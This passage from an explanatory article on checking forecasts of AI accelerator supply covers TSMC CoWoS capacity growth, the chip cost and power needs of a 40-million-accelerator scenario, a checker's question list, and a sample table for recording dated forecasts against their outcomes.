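The record doesn't support an error band for 2030, so a checker can instead report the growth that the scenario requires. If the scenario needs the equivalent of 1 million wafers a month at the end of 2030, capacity has to grow 66% a year for three years from the 220,000 forecast for the end of 2027. That is slower than TSMC's growth from 2023 to 2026, when capacity roughly doubled each year, but faster than the 41% a year that investors cited by 聯合新聞網 expect as capacity goes from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028.

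### If demand, power or money runs out first

Packaging and memory forecasts matter little if buyers can't pay for the chips or power them, and buyers could struggle to pay for the 40 million accelerators. At about $28,000 each, the average for H100s and H200s in Nvidia's fiscal year to January 2025, they would cost $1.1 trillion. TrendForce expects the nine largest cloud companies to make capital investments of just over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027科技產業大預測／全球AI server出貨量年增36% 增幅優於2026年*. The chips would take about three-quarters of that, leaving a quarter for buildings, power, networking and everything else. Two-die accelerators will probably cost more than H100s, which would raise the chips' share.

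Power is also a serious obstacle. If each accelerator needed only the 1,700 watts that Epoch AI estimated for an H100 with cooling and other equipment, the 40 million would draw 68 GW. In 聯合新聞網's *集邦：明年AI ASIC出貨動能超越 GPU AI伺服器看增三成*, TrendForce names power shortages and delayed permits as major uncertainties for data-centre construction in 2028. It also expects investment to grow more slowly that year and some companies to cut spending.

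For 2027, however, TrendForce still lists CoWoS, HBM, substrates and rack assembly time among the limits on shipments. A drop in demand from one group of customers may not reduce total shipments while others are waiting. DIGITIMES cut its 2027 forecast for Nvidia by 500,000 chips after new US export rules, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. But the DIGITIMES analyst said Nvidia could redirect supply to other buyers, and expected no effect on sales before the end of 2026.

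A scenario that passes the component tests has enough parts but may still lack power or money, so the checker should test those separately and report the lowest limit. Capacity forecasts also assume continued demand. If buyers cut their orders, TSMC can delay its tools, and a forecast that looked like a cautious minimum will turn out too high.

### A checklist and a dated record

Before publishing a verdict, a checker should be able to answer these questions:

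- How many H100-equivalents does each accelerator supply, and who chose that number?
- Do the packages per wafer and the memory per chip fit the generation that will ship that year?
- Is the forecast a December rate or an annual total, and does it cover TSMC or the whole industry?
- Who made the forecast, on what date, and do other reports merely repeat it?
- How large were past errors at this horizon, and how many forecasts do they come from?
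- Which wafers will go to server processors and other products?
- Which input allows the fewest accelerators?
- Would power or money set a lower limit?
- Does the verdict judge the scenario today, or on the day its author published it?

Keeping old forecasts makes the next check easier. Silicon Almanac, a small reference site on the chip industry, keeps a record of Micron's estimates of the HBM market. It lists each figure by the date Micron gave it, keeps earlier figures when it adds new ones, and labels figures as disclosed, claimed, estimated by an analyst or derived from other numbers. A record for CoWoS needs a few more fields because many figures pass through several publications and even the outcomes are estimates.

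| Field | A forecast with a provisional score | A forecast still open |
|---|---|---|
| Date made | June 2025 | 1 December 2026 |
| Forecaster | DIGITIMES | DIGITIMES |
| Relayed by | – | 聯合新聞網 |
| Type of figure | Analyst estimate | Analyst estimate |
| Quantity and scope | CoWoS capacity, TSMC only | CoWoS capacity, TSMC only |
| Target date | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
| Value as stated | 88,000 wpm | 220,000 wpm |
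| Horizon | 18 months | 12–13 months |
| Outcome, with source and date | 130,000 wpm, press reports, September 2026 | – |
| Quality of the outcome | Provisional | – |
| Signed log error | +0.39 | – |
| Next review | When better figures for the end of 2026 appear | Early 2028 |
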